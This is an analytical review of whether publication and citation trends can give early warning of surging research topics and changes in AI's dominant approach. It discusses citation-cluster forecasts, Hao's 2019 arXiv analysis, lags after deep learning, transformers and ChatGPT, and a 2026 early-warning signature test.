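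The computing row is the strongest evidence for early warning. An analyst could have read about roughly 259 communities instead of 3,261 and found 111 of the 172 that were about to surge. A flagged community was eight times as likely to surge as one picked at random. In computer vision and language, the discipline closest to modern AI, half of the flagged communities surged, and the method missed 10 of the 43 surges. Six of the nine broad fields met the FUSE standard on each map. Within computing, nine of eleven disciplines met it on the first map and ten on the second.

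Klavans and colleagues suggest that growth in fields such as political science and climate research might show up first in the popular media. They also observe that forecasts worked best in the fields whose papers are cited most often in patents, but they don't claim to know why.

There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Klavans and colleagues fitted the formula's weights to the forecasts for 2013 and 2014, whose outcomes were known by 2017, so the 2014 results come from data that helped set the weights. With only four weights and more than 160,000 cases, the formula cannot have been overfitted much, and the weights were broadly similar in other years, but nobody had this formula in 2014. Performance also varied from year to year. On the first map, CSI fell below 25% for the forecast years 2010 to 2012, and the researchers could not say whether the cause was the clustering algorithm,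 the way they added later papers or something else.

A larger concern is the 20-paper minimum. With every community included, neither map reaches a CSI of 25% in any year. There are good reasons to exclude small communities. One that publishes five papers a year meets the growth threshold if it publishes seven three years later, which may be chance, and many tiny communities vanish after a few years. Users of the forecasts had also shown little interest in communities with fewer than 20 papers. But a new approach to AI has to start small, so the accurate version of the method applies to it only after it has attracted a modest following.

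### The forecasts by name

The published lists of top forecasts show what kind of growth the method finds. These are the ten computing communities with the highest scores on the first map in 2014, with the yearly growth in their share by 2017:

| Rank | Community | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software-defined networks | 45.9% |
| 2 | Direct communication between devices | 27.8% |
| 3 | Mobile security and malware | 11.2% |
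| 4 | Twitter event detection | 9.3% |
| 5 | Nature-inspired optimisation | 17.9% |
| 6 | Computation offloading | 34.6% |
| 7 | Appliance load monitoring | 4.4% |
| 8 | Energy efficiency of cellular networks | −1.0% |
| 9 | Wireless charging of electric vehicles | 20.2% |
| 10 | Internet of things | 54.8% |

Eight of the ten grew exceptionally, whereas a random ten would on average have included fewer than one that did. These are excellent growth forecasts, but none of the ten is about deep learning, which had taken the lead in AI about two years earlier and was spreading through the field as the forecast period began. A reader in 2014 would have learned about phone networks from the list, but not where AI was heading.

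The method may still have flagged some deep learning research despite this omission. Klavans and colleagues published only the top ten of about 259 flags in computing, about 65 of which were in computer vision and language. The method correctly flagged 33 of the 43 surging communities in that discipline, and it would be surprising if none of those 33 used deep networks. But any that did would have appeared as separate entries under their own subjects, and an analyst would have had to notice what they had in common.

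The second map, which had the benefit of hindsight, produced a worse top ten for the same year. Only six of its ten communities grew exceptionally. One of the other four had no clear theme beyond general computing, and its share then shrank by 77% a year. The five largest communities all grew exceptionally, but only one of the five smallest did. Klavans and colleagues suspect that the algorithm creates too many small communities for earlier years.

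They also published a live forecast, made with data up to 2018, for the discipline that covers computer vision and language. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, ranked first. They were followed by fault diagnosis in machinery and convolutional neural networks, the standard design for analysing images at the time. The rest were image segmentation, "deep computational models", image captioning, hate speech detection, ReLU networks (a type of neural network), learning from few examples, and word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar lists.

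By 2018 the list was full of deep learning, which was no longer news to anyone in the field. It had no entry for language models or for the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and on which language models have been built since. On a charitable reading, the flag on the word-embedding community, which had 1,831 papers that year, was correct in the way the theory of migration predicts, because much of the early work on language models was going on there. That may well be true, but the entry would have led a reader in 2018 to expect more papers on word embedding, and the transformer soon made the older word-embedding techniques much less important.

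Klavans and colleagues said they looked forward to scoring the 2018 forecasts once they had added papers up to 2021, but they do not appear to have published a score. Scoring may also be hard because research communities can split. On a later map that they drew from a different database, Murdick and Klavans found that a 2018 community working on GANs for image editing had split by 2021 into four, working on filling gaps in video, biometric security, the internal representations of images, and video compression. Whether the original community grew depends on whether one counts papers inside the old boundary or adds up the papers in its successors.

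### Later versions

The group improved the method within two years. The dataset for the new version, *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022), covers 20,747 communities and 81 indicators, with growth over three and four years from 2016. Murdick and Klavans say that this version met the FUSE benchmark in most fields of science, and that most of the gain came from drawing better communities and less from better indicators. Its accuracy over all the communities seems to have been 32.2, presumably a CSI in per cent. Further work raised it to 39.6 by smoothing the indicators over time and choosing two indicators separately for each of 26 fields. These scores are also on past data, and the choice of indicators drew on known outcomes.

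Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which paid for the 2022 work, had already applied the 2020 formula to AI. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) grouped 104.9 million papers from four databases, including a large Chinese one, into communities. They kept the formula's weights but replaced the change in reference age with a measure of how recently other papers had cited the community's work. They flagged the 2,000 highest-scoring of 55,975 communities for growth between May 2020 and May 2023. Of the 600 communities in which most papers were about AI, 161 (27%) were flagged, compared with 3.6% of communities across all of science.

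Rahkovsky and colleagues also tested the formula on three earlier periods, with nine random starts of the clustering algorithm for each. The average CSI was 17% over all fields and 19% for AI, well short of the 25% benchmark. They attribute the shortfall to their mix of databases, which allows fewer citations to be matched and so makes communities less distinct. For AI the score ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because different runs of the algorithm grouped much the same papers into different sets of AI communities. A single good result for a field as small as AI may therefore owe a lot to luck. The version that Georgetown later put online did even worse, with a precision of about 10%, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*.

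The Georgetown forecast dates from just after OpenAI released GPT-3 and covers the years in which language models became the basis of the most capable general-purpose systems. Of the AI communities it flagged, 49% were in computer vision and 12% in language. Among the five strongest language forecasts, "text completion" ranked second, after natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and ahead of conversation models, word embeddings across languages and hate speech detection. Text completion is what a language model does, so this is the closest match in any of these lists to the approach that took over. But it was one of 161 flags, and nothing in the ranking marked it as more important than the others.

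### From growing topics to a new dominant approach

Correctly flagging a community for exceptional growth falls well short of correctly forecasting the next dominant approach. A community that publishes 20 papers a year counts as growing exceptionally if it publishes about 27 three years later. This is useful to someone who manages research grants, but it has almost no bearing on what the best AI systems will be built on. A higher score also doesn't mean that faster growth is coming, because the score only ranks communities by how likely they are to pass the threshold. In the 2014 list, the internet of things ranked tenth but grew fastest.

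The method makes a separate forecast for each community, but an approach takes over by beating its rivals, often in many communities at once. Combining the flags might help. If an analyst in 2014 had tagged every flagged community by the technique it used, and found deep networks in most of those working on images, speech and text, that would have been a real signal about research effort. Klavans and colleagues did not try this, and someone would have to choose the right tag in advance.

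As with ETO's clusters, papers newer than the first map could only join existing communities, so the forecasts that were free of leaked citations could never flag a new one. The second map can contain new communities, but it finds them partly with later citations. This is probably a minor limitation for science as a whole, as the theory of stable communities suggests, but language models are a hard case for that theory. Murdick and Klavans, who now redraw the map for each five-year window, find 9 communities on language models in the papers of 2014 to 2018 and 92 in those of 2020 to 2024. The number of papers in them rose only about two and a half times, from 12,273 to 30,220, so much of the change came from communities splitting into smaller ones. Nearly all the papers in one of the 92, on using large general-purpose models to outline structures in medical images, date from 2023 or 2024.

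In 2020 Murdick, Klavans and Boyack called births and deaths of research communities uncommon. In 2026 Murdick and Klavans say that communities routinely break up and merge at the frontier, and they treat this as a signal in itself. The two statements are compatible, since 92 communities are fewer than one in a thousand of those on the map, but those few are the ones that matter to someone forecasting AI. The new method groups papers that cite the same earlier work, so a new cluster can form before its own papers have collected citations. It also predicts something different, the average number of citations that a community's papers will receive, and accounts for 67% to 73% of the variation between communities. Murdick and Klavans say this is not precise enough to forecast individual breakthroughs.

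The method may also do badly with old ideas that return. Among the larger communities in 2013, 17,712 had last peaked three or more years earlier, and only 22 of these later grew exceptionally. Part of the reason is the growth rule, which requires a community to regain its old share before any growth counts. Klavans and colleagues accept that this delays the signal for volatile communities. Neural networks were popular in the 1990s and boomed again after 2012, so a community that had survived from the 1990s could have been recovering for years before it qualified. Newer communities on deep learning would not have faced this delay.

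CSET's own researchers have come to describe the data as an aid to experts. "Data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions", write Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*. They selected 17 AI clusters that contained prominent papers by US defence researchers and that other clusters cited heavily, and showed them to six people who knew the military's work on AI. A fast-growing cluster on detecting forged images surprised the experts, who thought it worth pursuing. They also asked why large language models were missing, two years after ChatGPT. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this to the delay between a discovery and the papers that follow it, and to their selection rules, which favoured the basic research that the military tends to publish. The participants with the widest personal networks for spotting new technology benefited least from the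 exercise.

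## The view that papers follow the breakthrough

The main objection to forecasting from papers is that by the time the number of papers on a topic rises, people in the field already know why. For example, two years after ChatGPT, experts asked why language models were missing from a list of AI research clusters.

The evidence for this view is mostly that, in past shifts, the breakthrough came before the growth in papers. Another argument is that the causes of such shifts, such as faster computers, lie outside the literature, so papers could not predict a shift even if publication were instant.

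### The 2019 forecast that deep learning might end

The best-known attempt to work out where AI is heading from arXiv papers is a piece of journalism, Hao's (2019) *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, written for MIT Technology Review. Hao tracked the words used each year in the abstracts of all papers in arXiv's "artificial intelligence" section up to 18 November 2018 and found three shifts.

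The first shift ran from the late 1990s to the early 2000s, when researchers gave up knowledge-based systems, which apply hand-written rules, for machine learning. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" fell furthest, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose most. Hao attributes the shift to the ambitious projects of the 1980s, which needed so many rules to be useful that they became slow and expensive.

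The second shift began in the early 2010s. Until then neural networks had competed with other ways of finding patterns in data, including Bayesian networks, which link variables by probabilities, and support vector machines, which separate classes of examples by finding the widest gap between them. After 2012 neural networks became much more common than these other methods. The third shift was a rapid rise in mentions of reinforcement learning in the last few years of the data.

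Hao reported no fall in deep learning. The suggestion that its era might soon end came from a pattern that Hao described with help from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. Each decade had its own leading technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos expected the pattern to continue in the 2020s but did not claim to know which technique would come next.

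Some readers treated this as a finding. The subheading in beSpacific's repost of *We analyzed 16,625 papers* describes the era of deep learning as "coming to an end", but in a copy of the original printed in 2022 it reads "may come to an end". In *Time to Upgrade*, an article for the news site Futurism, Robitzki wrote as if researchers were already turning away from deep learning, which Hao's data did not show.

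Nearly eight years later, every leading AI system still uses deep learning. Google researchers had published the transformer, which became the leading design of the 2020s, 17 months before Hao collected the abstracts, and Google had released BERT, a language model built on it, one month before. Hao's article doesn't mention the transformer or BERT.

The decade pattern was also weaker evidence than it looked for what would come next, because it rested on only six entries and the length of each reign depends on how one divides up the approaches. Symbolic methods and knowledge-based systems both relied on hand-written rules, and Bayesian networks and support vector machines were both forms of statistical learning. If those pairs are merged, each approach led for about twenty years, which would put the end of deep learning nearer to 2030. With a finer division, the pattern arguably held, since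 transformers replaced earlier kinds of neural network in language research within a few years of the article.

Hao acknowledged the sample's limits. The arXiv section goes back only to 1993 and holds a fraction of each year's work. It also holds only a small part of the AI research on arXiv, because researchers who work on images or language often post in other sections. *Deep learning, deep change* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) uses about 134,000 arXiv papers selected from all of computer science and the machine learning section of statistics, eight times as many as Hao had.

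### What came first in each shift

A forecaster relying on publication records in the early 2000s would have turned away from neural networks. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been out of favour for five years. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference had pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while "support vector machines" and "Bayesian networks" were positively correlated with it.

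This remark about a correlation is second-hand and includes no figure, and the correlation could be due to weaker submissions as easily as to unfriendly reviewers. Either way, a count of accepted papers would have made neural networks look even less popular among authors than they were.

Simard and colleagues then reported that a neural network had an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. This was the best result they knew of, and the best support vector machine in their comparison reached 0.6%. The comparison was not quite even, because the neural network's lead came from training on digits that the researchers had distorted in a new way. With simpler distortions, it only matched the support vector machine. Still, a forecaster who looked at results on this task would have thought better of neural networks than one who looked at titles. But reading digits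 is a small task, and nothing in 2003 showed that the method would do as well on photographs.

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million images, and from 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to classify pictures. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) reports that no entries used deep learning in 2010 or 2011. One did in 2012, from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, and it won by more than ten percentage points. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. It is clear in this case that the breakthrough came before the wider shift, because the contest was the same every year and the entrants could all see who had won.

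Papers shifted toward deep learning after 2012. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) compared the vocabulary of leading AI conferences before and after that year. Terms such as "convolutional neural network" were rare before 2012 and common afterwards, while terms for support vector machines and Bayesian methods declined. Klinger and colleagues found that deep learning's share rose across nearly all computer science subjects on arXiv after 2012. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* reports that the number of deep learning papers on arXiv grew almost sixfold in five years.

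The break in 2012 is barely visible under a broader definition of deep learning. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) covers all the sciences, and its counts start long before 2012 and evidently include older work on neural networks. They rise from 1,477 documents in 1993 to 12,227 in 2012 and 28,013 in 2018, or about 12% a year before 2012 and 15% a year after it. An analyst using these totals might have missed the shift to deep learning.

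People in the field did not need paper counts to recognize the breakthrough. *Deep Learning 2012*, a post on a machine learning blog, calls 2012 a rare "capability breakout" and lists as signs a win in a data-science competition, wide use in speech recognition, support from industry and gains in image recognition.

Hao names AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go, as the breakthrough for reinforcement learning, and says that it beat the world champion in October 2015, with an immediate effect on research. The October match was against the European champion, Fan Hui, and DeepMind kept it private until January 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that March. Any papers that AlphaGo prompted therefore date from 2016 at the earliest, and DeepMind had already raised interest in reinforcement learning in 2013 with a system that learned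 to play Atari video games.

The rise then levelled off. In the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, papers on reinforcement learning and its sub-topics grew 8.7-fold between 2017 and 2025, from 138 to 1,202, but total papers grew 8.1-fold, so the topic's share went from 5.6% to 6.1%. These data start too late to show the first response to AlphaGo, but they show that Hao's third shift did not continue at its pre-2018 pace.

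The transformer spread more slowly than its later importance might suggest. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) counted citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on computational linguistics. In 2021, 27% of papers cited the transformer paper, which was four years old, and 46.7% cited BERT, which was three years old. The only other work to pass 20% in any year was GloVe, a 2014 method for representing words as numbers, which reached 21% in 2019.

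Gururaja and colleagues also interviewed 26 language researchers, who repeatedly described the same sequence. After a key paper, many papers apply its method to different tasks. A researcher who had worked on images recalled that after 2012 "it felt like every other paper" retrained an ImageNet network on some new dataset. When the easy applications run out, work on the method's flaws becomes more common, and this sometimes leads to the next breakthrough.

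Papers on large language models seem at first to have followed the breakthrough. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, but Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword through 2022 (under 4% of all accepted papers in 2022). They found 944 in 2023 (7.8%) and 3,720 in 2025 (18.8%). ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, just before the rise.

But ChatGPT can't have caused all of the rise in 2023. Of that year's five conferences, ICLR and CVPR had submission deadlines before its release, and ACL and ICML had theirs within two months after it. Only NeurIPS, with a deadline in May, gave researchers much time to respond. Many of the 944 papers must have come from projects that began while GPT-3 was the best-known model, so the rise lagged its real trigger, GPT-3, by closer to three years than one.

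The date of the surge also depends on the search terms. In *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) searched Web of Science, a large database of journals and conference proceedings, for "large language model" and the names of particular models, including BERT. They found 5,752 publications from January 2017 to 20 February 2023, with a sharp jump between 2019 and 2020, well before ChatGPT's release.

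They also extended the trend line to forecast 2,486 publications for 2023, but called the forecast conservative because interest had surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The line was fitted to papers written before those releases, so it could not reflect their effect.

| Approach | What came first | When papers rose | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for images | Best known result on handwritten digits, 2003 | After 2012 | About 10 years |
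| Deep learning | ImageNet win, autumn 2012 | Nearly all ImageNet entries by 2014 | About 2 years |
| Reinforcement learning | AlphaGo's first win made public, January 2016 | Rapid rise on arXiv by late 2018 | Under 3 years |
| Transformer | Google's paper, June 2017 | 27% of ACL Anthology papers cite it in 2021 | 4 years |
| BERT | Release, October 2018 | Sharp jump in Web of Science in 2020 | 1 to 2 years |
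| Large language models, from GPT-3 | Release, May 2020 | Keyword count at five conferences jumps in 2023 | 3 years |
| Large language models, from ChatGPT | Release, November 2022 | The same jump in 2023 | Under 1 year |

The lags are not strictly comparable. Some run to a first jump and others to a high level of use, and the ImageNet figure counts contest entries, which respond faster than papers. The lags are all positive, but starting from famous events and looking for the papers that followed will always produce this result. A fairer test would start from surges in papers and look for events before and after them.

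### Causes outside the literature

The first row of the table doesn't fit a simple version of this view well, because almost nobody followed up on a striking result from 2003. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave an explanation in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", arguing that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

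Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had the essential algorithms by the end of the 1980s. These ran slowly on ordinary processors but fast on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and within a year another team had done comparable work with a few graphics processors.

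The 2003 paper fits this account. Simard and colleagues noted that their computers were about 30 times faster than those of eight years earlier and blamed the unpopularity of convolutional networks on how hard the networks were to program. They recommended using the largest possible training set, and ImageNet later provided a large one for photographs. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the most notable training runs doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that.

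Gururaja and colleagues describe a similar "software lottery" in language research, in which researchers try the methods that shared software makes easy. One interviewee used PyTorch, a programming library, simply because everyone else did.

If Hooker is right, a forecaster in 2009 would have learned more from the price and speed of graphics chips than from that year's abstracts. This is easier to say in hindsight, though, because faster chips help many methods, and the forecaster would still have had to guess which would gain most.

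In March 2019, two months after Hao's article, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson", which offers a rule for guessing which approach will win. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that use more computing power win in the end, by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the problem into their systems. This was satisfying and helped for a while, but the gains ran out, and methods based on large-scale search and learning overtook it.

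Publication share may therefore mislead in a consistent direction. For years, most papers can go to the approach that is about to lose, since adding knowledge to a system brings steady small gains that researchers can publish. Sutton's rule would have done better than the decade pattern in 2019, because deep learning gained most from extra computing power. The rule would have helped less in choosing between kinds of deep learning. AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning also used enormous computing power, and a forecaster applying the rule that year could reasonably have picked it over language models.

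Sutton and Hooker leave open the possibility of forecasting a change of approach from something other than papers, but Karl Popper's objection goes further. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which holds because anyone who could fully state a future discovery would already have made it.

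Popper opposed the idea that history follows laws that a theorist can discover, but he accepted more limited predictions, such as that certain economic developments will occur under certain conditions. His argument rules out predicting the transformer from the papers of 2010. It has less force against a 2019 forecast that the transformer would spread, because the discovery was public by then.

Even so, nobody knew in 2019 whether a much larger model could do tasks it hadn't been trained for. OpenAI's GPT-2, released that year, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). The question stayed open until someone built a model more than 100 times larger, GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A publication count could show that many researchers were interested in transformers, but not how that experiment would turn out.

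### Whether large fields give less notice

Johan Chu and James Evans add a reason to expect less warning as the field of AI grows. Their 2021 paper "Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field publishes many papers, citations go disproportionately to works that are already well cited, and the list of most-cited works changes little. Chu and Evans think that scholars with too many papers to read rely on well-known works. They conclude that in such fields a new paper can no longer become widely known by spreading gradually.

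Burst detection and growth forecasts are designed to find gradual diffusion. If Chu and Evans are right about AI, a new approach will either stay obscure or become prominent suddenly, and a rising paper count will mostly reflect more work on the approach that is already dominant.

AI shows signs of this. According to *A narrowing of AI research* (2020), the variety of topics in AI papers on arXiv grew while deep learning was emerging, then stagnated and perhaps began to decline. One person Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought that anyone who tries to break with the current approach will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". But far more interviewees blamed poor reviewing on the field's rapid growth than on hostility to new ideas.

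Dotan and Milli describe how an approach can become entrenched. Researchers who commit to deep learning build tools and collect data that suit it, companies design chips for it, and the field starts to judge all methods on tasks with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. On this account, papers record a shift and also help sustain it by attracting people and money to the approach, even if a contest result started the shift.

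BERT is a counterexample to the stronger claim that crowded fields stop changing. Nearly half of computational linguistics papers cited it within three years, while the number of people publishing in the field was growing fast. But when a work spreads this quickly, forecasters have little time to notice it before it is widely cited, and that is the part of Chu and Evans's finding that matters here. Their evidence is a correlation across whole subjects over decades, so it may not describe a field where researchers post preprints within days.

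### Whether a late signal can still be early enough

Publication trends could give early warning of a change in the dominant approach even if every lag in the table is correct. Forecasters usually need to know about an invention before it becomes dominant, which can take years, rather than on the day it appears. A signal that comes two years after a breakthrough is still useful if it comes four years before the new approach becomes dominant.

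Deep learning gives this reply some support. In July 2011, more than a year before the ImageNet win, Socher (2011), in *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, noted that the conference had four separate sessions on neural networks and guessed that they were making a comeback, though "maybe it's too early to call". This rough count is only one observation. Nobody has checked how many other topics had four sessions at a conference but never became dominant.

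Outside image recognition, publication trends could still give useful warning after 2012. In the natural sciences, the number of papers that use deep learning began to rise every year only from 2012, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026). Google did not move its translation service to neural networks until late 2016, so an analyst who saw the share of deep learning papers climbing in 2013 and 2014 would have had two or three years' notice. But the ImageNet result was public before those papers were, and it suggested the same change. The papers added confirmation that other researchers could make the method work on their own problems. The 2003 result on digits was not followed by similar confirmation, so a forecaster who compared the two cases could have told them apart by about 2014.

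Papers on reinforcement learning surged from 2016 to 2018, but it did not become the basis of the best systems for at least the next six years. It was the most common single topic at the five conferences until 2024, yet it made up only about 6% of papers, even with all its sub-topics included. Developers now use it to train reasoning models, but those are still language models.

The transformer and BERT are the best evidence for the reply. Citations to BERT and the jump in Web of Science were visible by 2020 or 2021, one to two years before ChatGPT. The keyword count at the five conferences stayed low throughout, so an analyst would have had to follow citations or model names to see the change. A forecaster who relied on the papers of 2021 would have correctly expected pre-trained transformers to lead, but would probably have expected models like BERT to dominate rather than models like GPT-3,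 the kind that ChatGPT made famous. BERT reads a passage as a whole, and researchers retrained it for each task, such as classifying reviews or finding names, while GPT-3 writes text and can take on a new task from a written instruction.

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed researchers in the field between November 2022 and May 2023. The researchers disagreed about whether building ever larger models was a routine way to exploit a known method or a source of new discoveries, though most saw it as routine.

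The reply mostly fails for GPT-3 and ChatGPT, at least for an analyst who counted the phrase "language model". That count first jumped in 2023, after the best systems had changed and only about a year before language models led the paper counts. Khanbayov and Kurban designed their early-warning signature to identify topics earlier, while they are still small.

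## Tests on AI's own literature: do warning signs appear before a topic surges?

Khanbayov and Kurban started from five topics that had already surged: transformers, diffusion models, large language models, neural radiance fields (which rebuild a 3D scene from photographs) and 3D Gaussian splatting (a newer method for the same task). They looked for signs that such topics might show while still small. In June 2026 they published a test of whether those signs, measured in 2022, would have identified the topics that surged over the next three years.

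### The four signs

A topic has the early-warning signature in a given year if it meets all four of these criteria:

- Recency: it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Acceleration: its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly steps.
- Spread: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- Scale: it had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

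The recency rule keeps out older terms that are merely popular, and the upper limit on scale keeps out topics that everyone in the field already follows.

Diffusion models, for example, had 128 papers in 2022 and next to none before 2021. They appeared at several conferences at once, so on the published counts they met all four criteria. By 2025 they had 16 times as many papers. The warning came before most of this growth, but it was late for predicting systems, since the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which both use diffusion, had come out earlier in 2022.

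Khanbayov and Kurban applied the criteria to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, then checked which topics surged, meaning that their paper count at least tripled in some year up to 2025.

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 surged, a precision of 27%. Recall was 63%, since 30 topics surged in all. The base rate was 30 out of 223, or 13.5%, so a flagged topic was twice as likely to surge as one picked at random. The critical success index (CSI) is 19 ÷ 82, or 23%, just short of the 25% benchmark from the FUSE programme. Flagging all 223 topics would have given a CSI of 13.5%.

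The signature therefore did better than chance. Seventy-one topics picked at random would include nine or ten of the surging topics on average, and would include 19 less than once in a thousand tries. But this calculation treats every topic as independent, and some of the labels are different names for the same subject, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

Khanbayov and Kurban's result is also weaker than the best result from citation clusters. They had to flag 32% of their topics to catch 63% of the surges, while Klavans and colleagues caught 65% by flagging 8% of the larger computing communities for 2014. The two tests define topics and surges differently, so the comparison is rough.

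### How much the tripling rule decides

The rule ignores the growth of the field, so it favours topics whose growth came late. A topic that went from 40 papers to 120 by 2025 would have counted as a surge, although its share of the field's papers rose only 1.32-fold, from 0.46% to 0.61%. Tripling by 2023 required a 2.16-fold rise in share.

The rule also makes it easy for small topics to qualify as surges. A topic with ten papers in 2022 needed only 30 in 2025, or 0.15% of that year's total. Because the rule compares the best of three years with a single starting year, an unusually quiet 2022 could also make an ordinary topic count as a surge.

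Khanbayov and Kurban name some of the errors. No topic's 2025 count can exceed its peak, so the peak limits how much its share could have grown between 2022 and 2025.

| Topic | Error | Peak count, relative to 2022 | Most its share can have changed by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | False alarm | 2.5× | +10% |
| Causal inference | False alarm | 2.5× | +10% |
| Contrastive learning | False alarm | 2.1× | −7% |
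| Offline reinforcement learning | False alarm | 1.6× | −29% |
| Interpretability | Miss | 4.4× | +94% |
| Generative models | Miss | 4.8× | +112% |

Federated learning (training one model across many devices without collecting their data in one place) and causal inference (working out what causes what from data) both more than doubled their paper counts. A threshold of 2.5 would have counted both as hits, but it would also have changed the results for other topics. Contrastive learning (training a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones) and offline reinforcement learning (learning from recorded actions rather than live trial and error) are clearer failures, because both had a smaller share in 2025 than when the signature flagged them.

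Both missed topics, interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs) and generative models, appeared in the data before 2020, so they failed the recency rule however fast they were growing. Like the growth rule of Klavans and colleagues, the recency rule puts old ideas that return at a disadvantage. It would have excluded neural networks in 2012 unless the analyst tracked "deep learning" as a separate topic.

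### How much hindsight went into the test

Khanbayov and Kurban say that they set every threshold using only data from 2017 to 2021, but their choice of criteria drew on later surges. One of the five cases that suggested the signature was 3D Gaussian splatting, which was introduced in a paper in August 2023. Large language models and diffusion models also surged after 2021. In their advice to researchers, Khanbayov and Kurban concede that the criteria "were tuned on those same cases". The measured precision is therefore probably too high, but finding out by how much would require repeating the test on surges that played no part in the design.

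The vocabulary may also have leaked information, since Khanbayov and Kurban presumably knew the later papers when they compiled their lists of variant phrases.

Sébastien Gracia, who runs a trend-detection project at the French company Loxyn, reviews earlier tests of this kind in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026). He calls Khanbayov and Kurban's work the closest thing found to a sealed prediction that someone later judged. It is still some way short of one because, as they acknowledge, they ran the test after the outcomes were known. They describe the signature as a screening tool rather than a forecasting model.

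The base rate also depends on which topics are in the pool, as Gracia's own project shows. It searches for medical topics that triple within three years and reach 100 papers. Picking 120 topics at random would have produced 1.8 successes from all the topics it tracked, but 26.7 from the detector's list of eligible candidates. Restricting the pool therefore improved the success rate about 15-fold before the detector ranked anything.

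Something similar could be happening here on a smaller scale. New, small topics probably triple more often than old, large ones, so the recency and scale rules may account for much of the result. Khanbayov and Kurban report only the combined result for all four criteria. A fair test of acceleration and spread would compare the flagged topics with others that were equally new and small. A list of every recent topic might do nearly as well.

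### Surges that were too small to test

Large language models were the biggest surge of the period, but it isn't clear that the signature detected them, because Khanbayov and Kurban name none of their 19 hits. Only five ACL papers had the label "large language models" in 2022. If the other four conferences had fewer than five between them, the topic fell below the minimum of ten papers and wasn't tested.

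A narrowly defined topic would have been too small to score, and counting every phrase that contains "language model" would not have solved the problem. That broader group may already have been over the limit of 300 papers in 2022, and it was almost certainly too old to be flagged under the recency rule.

The minimum also excludes the topics that later grew fastest. Of the ten topics that Khanbayov and Kurban now rate as their strongest candidates, eight had four papers or fewer in 2023. Reasoning had none in 2023 and 216 in 2025. The signature could not have flagged these topics in 2022, and the test does not count them as misses. The 63% recall therefore covers only surges among topics that were already visible three years before the end of the data.

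AUGUR, a method Gracia describes, tries to get round this limit by looking for existing topics in computer science whose researchers are collaborating at an increasing pace, on the theory that new topics come from such collaborations before they have a name. Its developers tested it on 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011. Precision reached 86% and recall 76% in the earlier years, with lower scores later. These scores are high, but the task is easier than predicting which topics will lead a field, because a topic counts as having appeared once it has five publications, and most topics that reach that number never lead a field.

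### The forecast for 2026 to 2028

Khanbayov and Kurban also applied the signature to the papers of 2025, and 126 topics met all four criteria. If the precision of 27% held, about 34 of these topics would triple by 2028. The number could be lower if the conferences grow more slowly than they did from 2022 to 2025, since tripling would then require a larger gain in share.

They focus on the topics that grew fastest between 2024 and 2025, but they did not test whether faster growth makes a flagged topic more likely to surge. The table lists six of these topics, with the count each must reach in some year up to 2028 to meet the rule from their own test.

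| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Needed for a surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | – | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Multimodal language models | 0 | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 1 | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Agents built on language models | 1 | 12 | 51 | 153 |
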